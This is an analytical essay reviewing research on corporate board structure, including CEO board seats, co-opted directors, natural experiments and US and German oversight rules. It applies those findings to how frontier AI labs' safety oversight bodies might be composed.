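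In *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022) matched board data on 2,844 listed US companies outside finance with records of the penalties they received between 2007 and 2020. As in the meta-analysis, having the chief executive also chair the board was associated with more violations. Unlike in the meta-analysis, so was board independence. Well-functioning audit committees were associated with fewer violations.

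The studies may disagree about independence because "more independent" means different things in their samples. Most listed US companies must already have an independent majority, so Eugster and colleagues were mostly comparing independent boards with very independent ones. On a board of eight with two executives, for example, replacing the one who isn't CEO with an outsider raises the share of independent directors from 75% to 88% and leaves the CEO as the only director who works at the company. Neville and colleagues' sample also includes countries with few or no rules on independence, where the same increase could give a board its first real outsiders.

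Timing could also explain it. A company that has just paid a large fine may appoint independent directors to reassure investors. Eugster and colleagues have the date of each penalty but not of the violation, which can be much earlier.

All these studies count only the misconduct that someone discovered. Suppose one company breaks the rules ten times and the authorities learn of two cases, while another breaks them five times and its vigilant directors help to expose three. The second company has the worse record even though it breaks the rules half as often. A board that makes a company more open can therefore appear to make it more dishonest. A count of published incidents at AI labs would have the same problem.

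### The chief executive as the only insider

Before 1990, only a handful of large US companies had a lone-insider board, on which the CEO is the only executive. By 2017, more than half of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed companies, had one (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, *Home Alone*, 2017). No stock exchange requires this. Companies went beyond the rule that a majority of directors must be independent and removed every other executive.

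Zorn and colleagues compared lone-insider boards with boards that had at least one other insider. They used two-stage least squares, which tries to isolate differences between boards that do not result from the companies' own condition. The method is only as good as the outside variables researchers can find for it. In a summary for the law firm Cooley, Posner (2017) reports that from 2003 to 2014, financial misconduct was 27% more likely at companies with lone-insider boards, average profits were about 10% lower, and CEOs were paid roughly 81% more than their peers, or an extra $4.6 million a year.

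The 27% is relative, so if 4% of companies with several insiders had a case of misconduct in some period, about 5% of those with a lone insider would. Misconduct here means a serious restatement, in which a company tells investors to stop relying on accounts it has already published.

Zorn and colleagues give two reasons why a second insider on the board might help. First, other executives see what the CEO does every day, so they can tell the outside directors when he takes credit for someone else's success or blames others for his own failure. A board can invite executives to give presentations, but as Posner notes, executives are unlikely to contradict a CEO who can easily fire them. Second, directors who know a capable replacement find it easier to challenge the current CEO.

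These results complicate the main argument for giving the CEO a seat, which is that he brings information. If no other executive is present, the outsiders hear about the company only from the person whose work they are judging. They have more information than they would without him, but little means of checking it. In the terms of the formal models, he is still a biased expert, and his seat doesn't give the board an independent source of information.

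Zorn and colleagues compared boards that had one insider with boards that had several, and found that companies with two or three insiders did not have the problems with pay and performance. This supports adding an executive to the board. It doesn't show that the CEO should leave, because the study included almost no companies without an insider on the board. The New Zealand results tentatively support keeping the CEO.

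Not every second executive would be suitable. Posner reports that the researchers advise choosing someone who asks hard questions, values candour and could become CEO, whatever their job title. Anthropic has a second insider on its board, but she is the CEO's sister. At a lab, the head of safety or research would be the obvious candidate, as long as the CEO could not easily remove them for speaking up.

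Outside scrutiny does not fully replace an inside source. Where many stock analysts followed a company, or large institutions owned much of it, lone-insider boards did less harm to profits and overpaid the CEO by less, but they were still linked to misconduct. Analysts and investors can see profits and pay in public documents, but they depend on the company's own people to learn that its accounts are wrong. An AI lab's outside critics are in much the same position with safety tests the lab has not published.

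### Who chooses the overseers

A CEO can also influence an oversight body by helping to choose its members. On many boards, a nominating committee selects the candidates for director. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) compared companies where the CEO sat on this committee, or that had no such committee, with companies where other directors chose the candidates. The first group appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who do not work for the company but have a conflict of interest, such as a business tie.

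The share price also rose less when these companies appointed an independent director. Investors seem to have doubted that someone chosen with the CEO's help would be as tough on him, even if they met the formal definition of independence. They may also have been reacting to something else about companies with powerful CEOs. Shivdasani and Yermack's data come from the United States between 1994 and 1996, before the stock exchanges tightened their rules.

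The new rules gave CEOs a smaller direct role in nominating directors but did not end their influence. In *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021) note that CEOs still approve the list of candidates, even if they don't choose them. They studied co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the current CEO took office, at listed US companies from 2001 to 2015. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of co-opted directors (a fairly large difference between companies) was associated with a 4.3% rise in misconduct, or about $323,000 in fines.

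Co-opted directors proposed fewer agenda items, went to fewer meetings and received more pay than was normal in their industry. Companies with more directors appointed before the CEO took office had significantly fewer incidents, and Zaman and colleagues found the same when they counted only independent directors. So it seems to matter when an independent director joined, as well as whether she passes the legal test for independence.

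The share of co-opted directors rises automatically the longer a CEO stays, which makes it hard to separate the effects of their loyalty from those of the CEO's long tenure. Zaman and colleagues tried to do so by looking at companies where the share had stayed constant for at least two years, and by matching companies that were otherwise alike. The link held, and it was strongest where the CEO had little power, although one might expect a powerful CEO to benefit more from friendly directors.

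A CEO may have helped to choose the independent directors on an audit committee, which bears on Neville and colleagues' result for these committees. *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (Carcello, Neal and colleagues, 2011) addressed this possibility. If committees that the CEO helped to choose prevent fewer restatements, then the CEO must stay out of selecting their members as well as out of their meetings.

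The measure of co-option is hard to apply to a lab whose founder has always been its CEO. At Anthropic, every outside director joined after Dario Amodei took office, including those the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected. Joining later suggests loyalty to the CEO only if the CEO influenced the appointment, and the trust exists partly to take that choice away from Amodei and his colleagues.

### Boards are not assigned at random

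Companies choose their boards for reasons that also affect their results. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, modeled the choice as a negotiation between the CEO and the existing directors over who will fill each vacancy. In their model, the CEO's bargaining power depends on how much better he seems than possible replacements. A CEO with a strong record can therefore insist on directors who will monitor him less closely than those a CEO with a weak record has to accept.

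A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that with a friendly board, 100 companies with a gifted CEO would each return 10% and another 100 with an average CEO would each return 6%, and that an independent board adds one percentage point at any company. Eighty of the gifted CEOs and 20 of the average ones get a friendly board. The companies with friendly boards then return 9.2% on average, and those with independent boards return 7.8%. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that independence lowers returns by 1.4 points, when it raises them by one.

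There is good evidence that boards differ in such systematic ways. Van Essen and colleagues found that in Asia the identity of a company's main owner influences the structure of its board. In New Zealand, Li and Roberts correctly predicted whether the CEO had a seat in 87% of cases, using facts such as the company's size, age and board make-up. One more independent director on a typical board of six lowered the chance that the CEO had a seat by about 11 percentage points. CEOs with seats had also been in the job longer, 5.2 years on average against 3.1, so any difference in performance could partly reflect good CEOs keeping their jobs longer.

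Statistical corrections help if researchers have measured what drove a company's choice of board, or have found something that changed the board without otherwise affecting the company. A CEO's perceived ability, the key factor in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, is hard to measure. Studies of rule changes, which force companies to alter their boards, therefore provide stronger evidence.

The problem is worse for AI labs because there are so few of them. Musk's control of SpaceX and Amodei's position at Anthropic both reflect how the companies began, who financed them and how much investors wanted each man in charge. If one lab has a better safety record than another, whether the CEO sits on the oversight body will be one of dozens of differences between them.

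### Shareholders' losses and other people's

The second limit is that most of these studies measure what shareholders gain or lose, whereas the worst harms from AI would fall on people outside the company. Hasija and colleagues found that boards which put monitoring ahead of providing resources, such as advice and contacts, may discourage strategic risks and so reduce financial performance, which they treat as a drawback. But a board that makes a lab take fewer risks may be doing what it should for the public, even though it would look like a failure in a study of profits.

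Research on corporate social responsibility (CSR) looks beyond shareholders, but much of it measures what companies publish. Hussain, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Board-level governance and corporate social responsibility*, pooled 89 studies and found that most board features are strongly linked to CSR disclosure, but only a few to CSR performance. A lab with a well-designed board might publish longer safety reports without running safer models. Board size and having a CSR committee were most closely linked to both disclosure and performance, which mildly supports the case for a dedicated safety committee.

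Some of the misconduct studies partly fill the gap. Zorn and colleagues' study of restatements does not, because false accounts mainly harm investors, and Neville and colleagues combine harms to investors with harms to others. The two studies of US penalties are more relevant because both use Violation Tracker, a database from the nonprofit Good Jobs First that includes penalties for unsafe workplaces, pollution, discrimination and cheating customers. In Eugster and colleagues' sample, most violations concerned safety, employment or the environment. Zaman and colleagues found that co-opted directors were associated with more environmental and workplace violations in particular, which is some direct evidence linking a CEO's influence over the board to harm to outsiders.

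But these are common, mostly modest offences. Eugster and colleagues cite an estimate that a listed US company has a 23% chance of receiving a penalty in a given year. A type of board that slightly reduces the number of such offences might do nothing to prevent a rare disaster, and a sample of ordinary companies contains too few disasters to tell. One kind of violation also doesn't predict another very well. Boards with more women had fewer environmental, safety and financial violations but more violations of employment and health law, so a result for factory safety may not apply to the release of an AI model.

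Violation Tracker also leaves out harm that breaks no law, and a lab could cause a lot of it while rules on AI are new and incomplete. Zaman and colleagues found that co-opted boards were associated with more violations that carry light penalties or do little lasting damage to a company's reputation. Where the law sets no penalty, directors who think only of shareholders have even less reason to object, even if they are independent of the CEO.

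## Studies that can show cause: rule changes, shocks and laboratory experiments

Because companies choose their own boards, researchers look for natural experiments, which are events that changed some companies' boards but not others. Suppose a new rule forces one group of companies to appoint more independent directors, while a second group already has enough. If the share of CEOs dismissed each year rises from 2% to 5% in the first group and from 2% to 3% in the second, a researcher would attribute two of the first group's three percentage points to the rule, because dismissals there would probably have risen by one point anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

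Much of the best evidence comes from a single episode, the US rule changes that followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required the audit committees of listed companies to consist entirely of independent directors. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq introduced rules requiring a majority of the board to be independent, and requiring fully independent committees to set pay and nominate directors.

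These rules took CEOs off some committees but let them stay on the board, so researchers can learn more from the rules about committees than about the CEO's board seat. The exchanges also required both affected and unaffected companies to hold regular executive sessions, so these studies cannot measure what the sessions achieve.

### Adding outsiders to boards

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the new rules to study the effect of adding outside directors. They found that it improved performance where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened performance where this was hard. Harris and Raviv's model predicts this pattern, because in the model insider control works better when insiders know much more than outsiders.

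The detailed figures below come from an earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), and may differ from the published ones. The draft covers 2,897 listed US companies. In 2000, 36% of them did not meet the audit committee rule that was introduced later. Over the next five years, these companies raised the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the others did. Duchin and colleagues estimated how performance responded to the part of the increase that the rule explained, leaving out changes that companies made for their own reasons.

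They measured information cost using stock analysts, who also have to judge a company from outside. They assumed that a company is hard to learn about if few analysts follow it, or if the analysts' earnings forecasts differ widely or turn out to be wrong. They combined the three measures into an index from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The table shows the estimated effect of raising the outsiders' share by ten percentage points, which is one seat on a board of ten. Tobin's Q compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets.

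| Measure, 2000 to 2005 | Low information cost | High information cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Tobin's Q | 19% higher | 31% lower |
| Total stock return over the period | 88 points higher | 69 points lower |

Adding outsiders had no clear average effect across all the companies. This suggests that the near-zero averages in the meta-analyses combine gains at some companies with losses at others. Based on the draft's figures, the effect on Q turns negative at about 1.8 on the index, slightly below the middle.

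The effects are too large to take literally. They imply that replacing one director in ten could raise a company's value by about 20% or lower it by about 30%. The draft's estimates for a switch from an insider majority to an outsider majority are even harder to believe, because they imply that Q would fall by almost three quarters at companies with a high information cost.

The draft's method may explain part of this. Its main equation includes information cost only in combination with the change in outsiders. If companies that were hard to forecast in 2000 lost value for another reason, such as the end of the dot-com boom, the equation could wrongly attribute some of that loss to their new directors. But the contrast appeared with all three measures of information cost, and in profits as well as share prices. The two kinds of company probably do differ, but by much less than the table suggests.

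### A chief executive who also chairs the board

A second natural experiment concerns CEO duality. In 1989 a trade agreement began to remove tariffs between Canada and the United States, which brought some US companies new competitors and new markets. The agreement had nothing to do with boards, and many people had expected Canadian voters to reject it. Yang and Zhao (2014), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, used it to compare companies whose CEO chaired the board with companies that had a separate chair.

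The numbers come from *When Does CEO Duality Add Value?*, which appears to be an early version of the same study. It follows 424 of the largest US companies from 1984 to 1993 and classifies them by whether the CEO was also chair in 1988, just before the agreement took effect. About 83% of the companies combined the two roles. In an industry with the average tariff, Tobin's Q at these companies rose by 6.0% after 1989 relative to the others. The difference was about 12% in industries that had a tariff before the agreement, and small and not statistically significant in those that had none.

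The gap opened because companies with a separate chair lost value. In an industry with the average tariff, their Q fell by about 5.9%, while Q at companies with duality stayed about the same. The paper's explanation is that one person in charge can decide faster, which matters more when competition is fierce. Frontier AI labs compete intensely, so the result might seem to favour the arrangement at Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX.

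But the trade agreement did not determine which companies had duality, and the CEOs who held both jobs may have been better to begin with. Acharya, Gabarro and Volpin argue that companies offer the chair's title as part of the package to recruit able CEOs, and found that companies change their arrangement about 50% more often around the time a new CEO arrives. Difference-in-differences removes any fixed advantage of having an able CEO, but not one that grows when competition increases, and ability could easily matter more in a crisis.

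Evidence from Britain is less favourable to duality. A 1992 code of practice called on listed companies to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. *When Does CEO Duality Add Value?* describes a study by Dahya and colleagues of 1,124 UK industrial companies from 1989 to 1996, which found no improvement in performance after companies split the roles. That is a reason to doubt that separation makes shareholders richer, but it does not suggest that separation costs them money.

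A 2018 paper by Hyeongsop Shim and co-authors, also called *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, studies how duality interacts with the rules on outside directors. It found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced performance at companies that had a separate chair in 2001, and that the effect was smaller where the chief executive was also the chair. It concludes that duality and board independence complement each other. One possible reason is that a board with more outsiders relies more on someone who can explain the company to them.

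### Whether outsiders need the CEO or only the information

The studies by Duchin and colleagues and by Yang and Zhao are the best statistical argument for the CEO's seat. Duchin and colleagues' result supports having insiders on the board where information about the company is hard for outsiders to get, and Yang and Zhao found that duality was a greater advantage where this was harder. A frontier lab is about as hard for an outsider to judge as any company, so an opponent of the seat has to explain why the result would differ at a lab.

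Neither Yang and Zhao's study nor Duchin and colleagues' compared CEOs who had a board seat with CEOs who did not. Yang and Zhao's, like other studies of duality, looked at whether the CEO also chaired the board. The rules in Duchin and colleagues' study required a certain share of outside directors but let CEOs keep their seats. To reach that share, a company could replace its finance director, a former employee or a supplier's representative, or it could add outsiders. If performance suffered, the board may have needed the directors who left, or the old members may have lost influence to newcomers who knew less. Either explanation would support keeping a second executive on the board at least as much as keeping the CEO.

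*Are All Inside Directors the Same?* (2011) supports this reading, although it only compares companies with one another. It found that companies with inside directors who also sat on other companies' boards performed better, especially where monitoring was difficult, and overstated their earnings less often. An executive with a reputation outside the company has less to lose by disagreeing with the CEO, so the kind of insider may matter as well as the number.

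A second answer is that how hard it is for outsiders to learn about a company can change. Duchin and colleagues treated this difficulty as a fixed feature of each company, and fewer than 2% of companies moved from one end of their scale to the other between 2000 and 2005. But *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* studied companies that the rules forced to become more independent, and found that information asymmetry and, to some extent, management's disclosures changed afterwards. It concludes that companies can adapt how transparent they are to what their boards need. If so, a lab that puts more outsiders in charge could make itself easier for them to understand by giving them staff, test results and direct access to researchers.

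The measure of information cost also fits AI labs imperfectly because it is based on analysts' earnings forecasts. A lab with long contracts and steady sales could have predictable earnings, yet its directors might not know whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid. The index would then put the lab in the group where outside directors do well, although on safety it belongs in the other group. Analysts also work mostly from public documents, while directors can demand private ones. A high score therefore shows that outside directors start with little information, but it doesn't measure how much they could get by asking.

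In *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, Kim and Lu compared CEOs whose boards had to become more independent with CEOs whose boards did not. The affected CEOs filled more of the top management jobs with people they had hired or promoted themselves, and with former colleagues. Kim and Lu suggest that these CEOs were making up for the influence they had lost over the board. A committee that excludes the CEO but takes its briefings from his appointees may therefore still hear his version of events. Overseers who want a second source would need some say over who holds the briefer's job, or at least over who can fire that person.

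The studies show that putting people in charge who do not understand the company can harm it, but not that the CEO needs a vote or the chair to prevent this. Other possible remedies include having the CEO attend as a guest, putting a second executive on the board, or having a team of testers report to the directors. Nobody has compared these remedies in a natural experiment.

### Taking the CEO off the nominating committee

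The same rules allow a more direct test of what happens when a CEO leaves an oversight body. Before 2003, many CEOs sat on the nominating committee, but the exchanges' rules ended this at most listed companies. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) examines whether boards then became more willing to dismiss a poorly performing CEO.

In their working paper, Guo and Masulis followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. In 2001, 25% of these lacked an independent majority on the board and 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee. They used news reports to decide which of 1,902 departures were forced, and counted 442. They left out dismissals for breaking the law or the company's code of conduct, because these may be unrelated to poor results. They then matched each affected company with unaffected ones in the same industry that had resembled it before the rules.

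Suppose a company's stock return drops from 23 percentage points above the market's to 20 below, roughly the difference between a good year and a bad one. At companies without an independent nominating committee, this drop used to raise the probability that the chief executive would be forced out by 1.7 percentage points. Guo and Masulis estimate that this effect grew by 2.0 points after the rules, allowing for the trend at other companies. For the rule requiring an independent majority on the board, the original effect was 1.5 points and the increase was 2.4. Almost all of the change came from the worst-performing fifth of companies.

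Boards that lacked an independent majority nearly always lacked an independent nominating committee too, so one rule's effect could be mistaken for the other's. But 925 of the companies already had an independent majority, and 61% of those still had to change their nominating committee. The companies that had to change it also became more likely to dismiss a failing CEO. Having independent directors on the main board had evidently not been enough while someone tied to management helped choose those directors.

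Of the companies without a fully independent nominating committee, 68% had the CEO on it. The rest had another executive or an outsider with ties to the company. Guo and Masulis compared these two groups and found that the change was larger where the CEO had been a member, but only when they measured performance by stock returns, not accounting profits. Before the rules, boards had also been slower to react to poor results where the CEO sat on the committee. This is the best causal evidence that a CEO's own presence weakens an oversight body, as distinct from the presence of insiders in general. It concerns a committee that chooses overseers, a task for which the CEO has little information that the other members could not find themselves.

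Making audit and pay committees fully independent, however, had no significant effect on dismissals. Guo and Masulis expected this because neither committee decides who sits on the board. They also cite Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2010), who found that companies forced to adopt an independent pay committee then raised their CEO's total pay. That agrees with the New Zealand finding that pay grew more slowly when the CEO sat on the pay committee. It may also mean that CEOs with less secure jobs want more money for the risk.

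Kay and Vojtech point out in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (2015) that the companies that had to change had originally chosen their old structure, and probably had features that led them to choose it. Other companies were also becoming more independent without being forced to. Matching accounts only for features that researchers can measure. As a further check, Guo and Masulis simulated 5,000 rule changes, and the real ones produced a stronger result than nearly all of them.

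A 2013 study by Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis, as described by Guo and Masulis, reached a similar answer by a different method. It used differences in how many potential directors live near each company. Companies with more of them nearby have more independent boards, for reasons that have little to do with how well the companies are run. The study found that independence made boards more willing to dismiss failing CEOs and improved company performance. It left out the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit directors from further away and most resemble a frontier lab's parent.

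All these studies define failure as a poor return for shareholders. A board that reacts faster to a falling share price might dismiss a CEO who had delayed a release for safety reasons. The evidence therefore suggests that overseers are freer to act against a CEO who did not help choose them, but how they use that freedom depends on their goals. The nominating rule also exempts controlled companies, so SpaceX would not have to keep Musk off its nominating committee.

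### Directors who arrive after the CEO

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) introduced the measure of co-opted directors that Zaman and colleagues later applied to misconduct. The study covered S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of a company's directors were independent, but 47% of all directors had joined after the CEO. The two shares were almost unrelated, so a board could look highly independent and still consist mostly of people who had joined under the current CEO.

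When the co-opted share was one standard deviation higher, or about 32 percentage points, the link between poor stock returns and forced CEO departures was almost two thirds weaker. On a fully co-opted board, it nearly disappeared. The overall share of independent directors had no significant effect on the link, but boards with more independent directors who had been there before the CEO reacted more strongly to poor results, even though these directors had hired the CEO and might have been expected to defend their choice.

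Coles and colleagues used the same exchange rules to test for cause. Companies without an independent majority had to appoint new independent directors, who by definition joined after the CEO. The rules therefore raised the co-opted share at these companies without the CEO having planned it.

Only the effect on pay was clear. A rise of ten percentage points in the co-opted share increased the CEO's pay by about 9%, compared with 2% in the ordinary correlational analysis. The effect on dismissals pointed in the same direction as before but was only marginally significant, and the effect on investment was no longer significant.

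This study is in tension with Guo and Masulis's, though both examine companies that had to appoint independent directors after 2002. Guo and Masulis treat these appointments as making the board stricter and find that it dismissed failing CEOs more readily, while Coles and colleagues treat them as making the board friendlier and find weak signs that it dismissed failing CEOs less readily.

Part of the disagreement could come from measurement, because Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, while Guo and Masulis checked news reports. A new independent director may also be stricter than the insider she replaces but more lenient than the directors who hired the CEO. However, Coles and colleagues found that co-opted directors are weak monitors whether or not they are independent, which counts against this explanation. A more likely explanation is that the date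 a director joins is only a rough guide to who chose her, and that it became a poorer guide once the rules had taken CEOs off nominating committees. For a lab, this suggests looking at who selected a director and treating the date she joined as a clue.

Loyal directors may also have advantages. *The bright side of co-opted boards* found that companies with more co-opted directors innovate more, and suggests that CEOs take more risks when a failed project is less likely to cost them their jobs. But Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, found that such boards adopt more takeover defences, which protect the CEO from outside discipline as well. A protected CEO at an AI lab could take more risks with a new model, or could hold it back for months without worrying that disappointed directors would replace him, and neither study settles which he would do.

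### Boards in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher decides who sits on which board, so companies' own choices cannot distort the result. The experiments closest to the question of the CEO's seat are in Gillette, Noe and Rebello's *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior* (2003). Some participants played insiders, who knew which decision was best for the institution but could gain personally from a different one. Others played watchdogs, who had no private information and no conflict of interest.

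When watchdogs took part, the groups made the best decision for the institution in the vast majority of cases. They did so without a penalty for insiders who contradicted each other, which earlier theory had suggested would be necessary. The result suggests that people who know little can control people who know a lot, which is more encouraging for outsiders than Duchin and colleagues' findings. But the watchdogs understood the game and knew exactly what the insiders stood to gain, while a lab's directors may not know which facts matter or how far the CEO's interests differ from theirs.

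Gillette, Noe and Rebello then compared kinds of board in *Board Structures Around the World* (2008). Boards controlled by insiders often chose what was best for the institution, even when they could have served themselves. Single boards controlled by outsiders did so most often. Two-tier boards, which separate supervisors from managers, did so more often than insider-controlled boards but were too cautious and frequently rejected good projects.

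In the laboratory, boards controlled by outsiders did well with one insider or several, which favours giving the CEO a seat on such a board. Zorn and colleagues, by contrast, found that real boards with a lone insider have more misconduct. But a lone insider in a laboratory has not been friends with the other members for years and did not help to choose them.

The experiment also treats a rejected good project like any other missed profit. For a safety committee, rejecting a good project means delaying a safe model, which may do far less harm than releasing a dangerous one. The caution that made two-tier boards perform worse could then be a reason to keep the CEO off the committee.

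These laboratory experiments usually rely on students, who play for small sums and will not meet again. They can show whether a set of rules gives people a reason to share information and vote honestly, but not how much a real director would give up to keep a seat or how a CEO would behave after years of working with the same people.

### Leaders who talk too much

Other experiments examine how a powerful person affects a discussion. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) report three studies in which groups worked on problems such as a simulated climb of Mount Everest. The researchers made some leaders feel powerful beforehand, for example by having them recall a time when they had power over others. These leaders talked more, the other members saw them as less open and shared less, and their groups performed worse.

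The effect depended on the person having a formal position as leader, so the experiment is more relevant to a CEO who chairs the board than to one who is an ordinary member. But a CEO who isn't the chair still has power over any executives in the room, and they may have more reason to stay quiet than a student does. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that the other members could contribute something useful, which suggests that a simple habit like asking everyone else to speak first might help.

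Francesca Gino's involvement is another reason to treat this study with some caution. Harvard University revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct involving data in four papers. She denies the misconduct, and this paper was not one of the four. It would be unwise to rely much on the exact size of its effects until other researchers have repeated the studies with more groups.

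Randall Morck (2008), in *Behavioral Finance in Corporate Governance*, reached a similar conclusion from much older experiments. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake, though the volunteers did not know it. In a standard version, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level because the experimenter told them to. Morck argues that directors defer to CEOs out of the same readiness to obey, even when doing so harms the shareholders they are supposed to serve.

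He was most interested in what made people stop. In one version, two experimenters gave the orders and then began to disagree about whether to continue. None of the 20 volunteers went on to the end, and 18 stopped exactly when the disagreement began. In another, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, and only 9 of 40 people obeyed to the end. Morck infers that boards would think more independently if they had a chair who was not the CEO, or committees that did not include the CEO.

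The two versions support different remedies. If a rival authority is what matters, the CEO can stay in the room as long as an equally respected chair is prepared to contradict him, but if physical distance is what matters, he should brief the members and leave. Milgram also tried a version in which one of the two experimenters took the place of the person receiving the shocks, and 13 of 20 volunteers obeyed the remaining experimenter to the end. A second authority seems to help only while people still see him as one, so an independent chair might not help if everyone knows the CEO could remove him.

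Later researchers have repeated only parts of this work, because ethics rules no longer allow the full procedure. Jerry Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped the experiment at 150 volts and found that 70% of volunteers were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. But he could not reproduce Milgram's finding that volunteers obey less when their peers refuse. When Milgram had two other participants refuse to continue, only 4 of 40 volunteers went on to the end. When Burger had one person refuse, 63% were still ready to go past 150 volts, not significantly fewer than without the refusal. The procedures differ too much for a strict comparison, but Burger's result is a reason to doubt that one sceptical director would change a board's mind while the CEO is there pressing for a decision.

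## What law and accident records in other industries show

Lawmakers and regulators have set rules on whether executives may sit on several kinds of oversight body, and the rules differ. The table compares three of them.

| Body | May the CEO be a member? | May the CEO chair it? | Other sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee of a listed US company | No | No | An auditor and advisers it chooses itself; anonymous complaints from staff |
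| Risk committee of a large US bank | Yes | No | Reports from a chief risk officer at least every quarter |
| Supervisory board of a German stock corporation | No | No | The auditor's findings; employees' representatives at companies with more than 500 staff |

All three rules keep the CEO from chairing the body but let its members invite him to a meeting. They differ on whether he can be a member, and the reasons their makers gave help explain why.

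### The audit committee

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set the strictest of the American rules. Its Rule 10A-3 (eCFR, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*) requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be a director who accepts no pay from the company except for board work. Members also cannot be affiliates of the company, such as people who control it.

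The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), which adopted the rule, confirmed that the ban on pay excludes officers and employees from the committee. It gave two main reasons for excluding them. First, managers may feel pressure to meet the market's short-term expectations, and pay tied to the share price can add to it, so they are badly placed to judge the company's accounts. Second, auditors and others need a forum separate from management where they can discuss their concerns candidly. The second reason would apply even to a CEO with no vote, whose presence could still discourage candor. It would also apply to concerns raised by a lab's head of safety, as well as those raised by an auditor.

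Besides excluding executives, the rule requires the committee to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, and to settle disagreements between the auditor and management. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the money the committee decides it needs. These powers give independent overseers the better access to information that Adams and Ferreira called for. A safety committee with equivalent powers would choose the lab's outside testers and receive their results directly.

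If a company has no audit committee, the whole board counts as one and every director must be independent, so the CEO could not be a director. Some foreign companies may let a representative of a major shareholder sit on the committee as an observer, but the text in the eCFR does not extend this to executive officers. The rules for relatives are more lenient. Payments to a member's spouse or young children count as payments to the member, but the SEC declined to cover all relatives and left the rest to the stock exchanges.

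Anthropic and SpaceX can use the controlled-company exemption to avoid some independence rules, but not the one for audit committees. A newly listed company needs at least one independent member on its audit committee for the first 90 days, and a majority for the rest of the first year. At SpaceX, a minority of the committee could in principle lack independence until about June 2027.

An audit committee's legal job is to oversee the company's accounts and their audit. If a lab hid a loss from investors, the matter would go to this committee, which by law excludes the CEO. But no equivalent US rule determines which directors would have to hear about a hidden bad result on a test of whether the lab's model can help people make weapons.

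### The bank risk committee

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks to have a risk committee, and the Federal Reserve (2014) set out the details in Regulation YY. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said the crisis had exposed material weaknesses in how supervisors regulated major financial institutions and assessed their risks.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) sets rules for the risk committees of banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. The committee's chair cannot have been an officer or employee of the company in the past three years, or be an immediate family member of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The regulation calls this an "independent committee" only in the sense that it has no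 other job and is not part of another committee. The other members can be executives, including the CEO.

The Federal Reserve considered requiring more than one independent member on a bank's risk committee, but kept the minimum at one. In the Federal Register (2014), it reported that some commenters opposed a higher minimum because managers could improve the committee's discussions, while two others wanted more independent members to broaden its experience. It encouraged banks to consider appointing more, but added that directors affiliated with the company "may complement" the independent ones. This is about as close as a regulator has come to endorsing a seat for the CEO on a body that oversees risk, although the Federal Reserve only permitted this and did not recommend it.

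Regulation YY also requires a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the committee and the CEO. Some commenters wanted the officer to report only to the CEO, since reporting directly to the board might reduce the officer's influence with other managers. Others wanted the officer to report only to the committee, so that an independent director could hear the reports without management's influence. The Federal Reserve required both, arguing that this would help the board oversee risk management and might also spread information through the company. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks, but the regulation does not give the committee sole power to dismiss the officer, which could matter given Kim and Lu's findings on CEOs' appointees.

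The two American rules may differ because the committees do different work. An audit committee mostly checks figures about the past, which a professional auditor can test without the CEO's help. A risk committee approves policies for risks the business is still taking, and managers know more about what those policies will do. The Federal Reserve first proposed that the committee approve the bank's risk management practices as well as its policies, but dropped the part about practices after commenters objected that these were management's job.

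A lab's safety committee resembles a bank's risk committee when it reviews the rules for future models, and it could benefit from having the CEO as a member for that work. Judging whether a finished model has passed its tests is closer to an audit.

### Two boards instead of one

German stock corporations have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which oversees it. According to *The Governance System of Germany* (Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, 2026), the supervisory board appoints and dismisses the managers, sets their pay and advises them on strategy, and its approval is required for major decisions. No one can sit on both boards, so the CEO cannot be a member of the board that can dismiss him. The American rules are less strict because they only keep the CEO off a committee.

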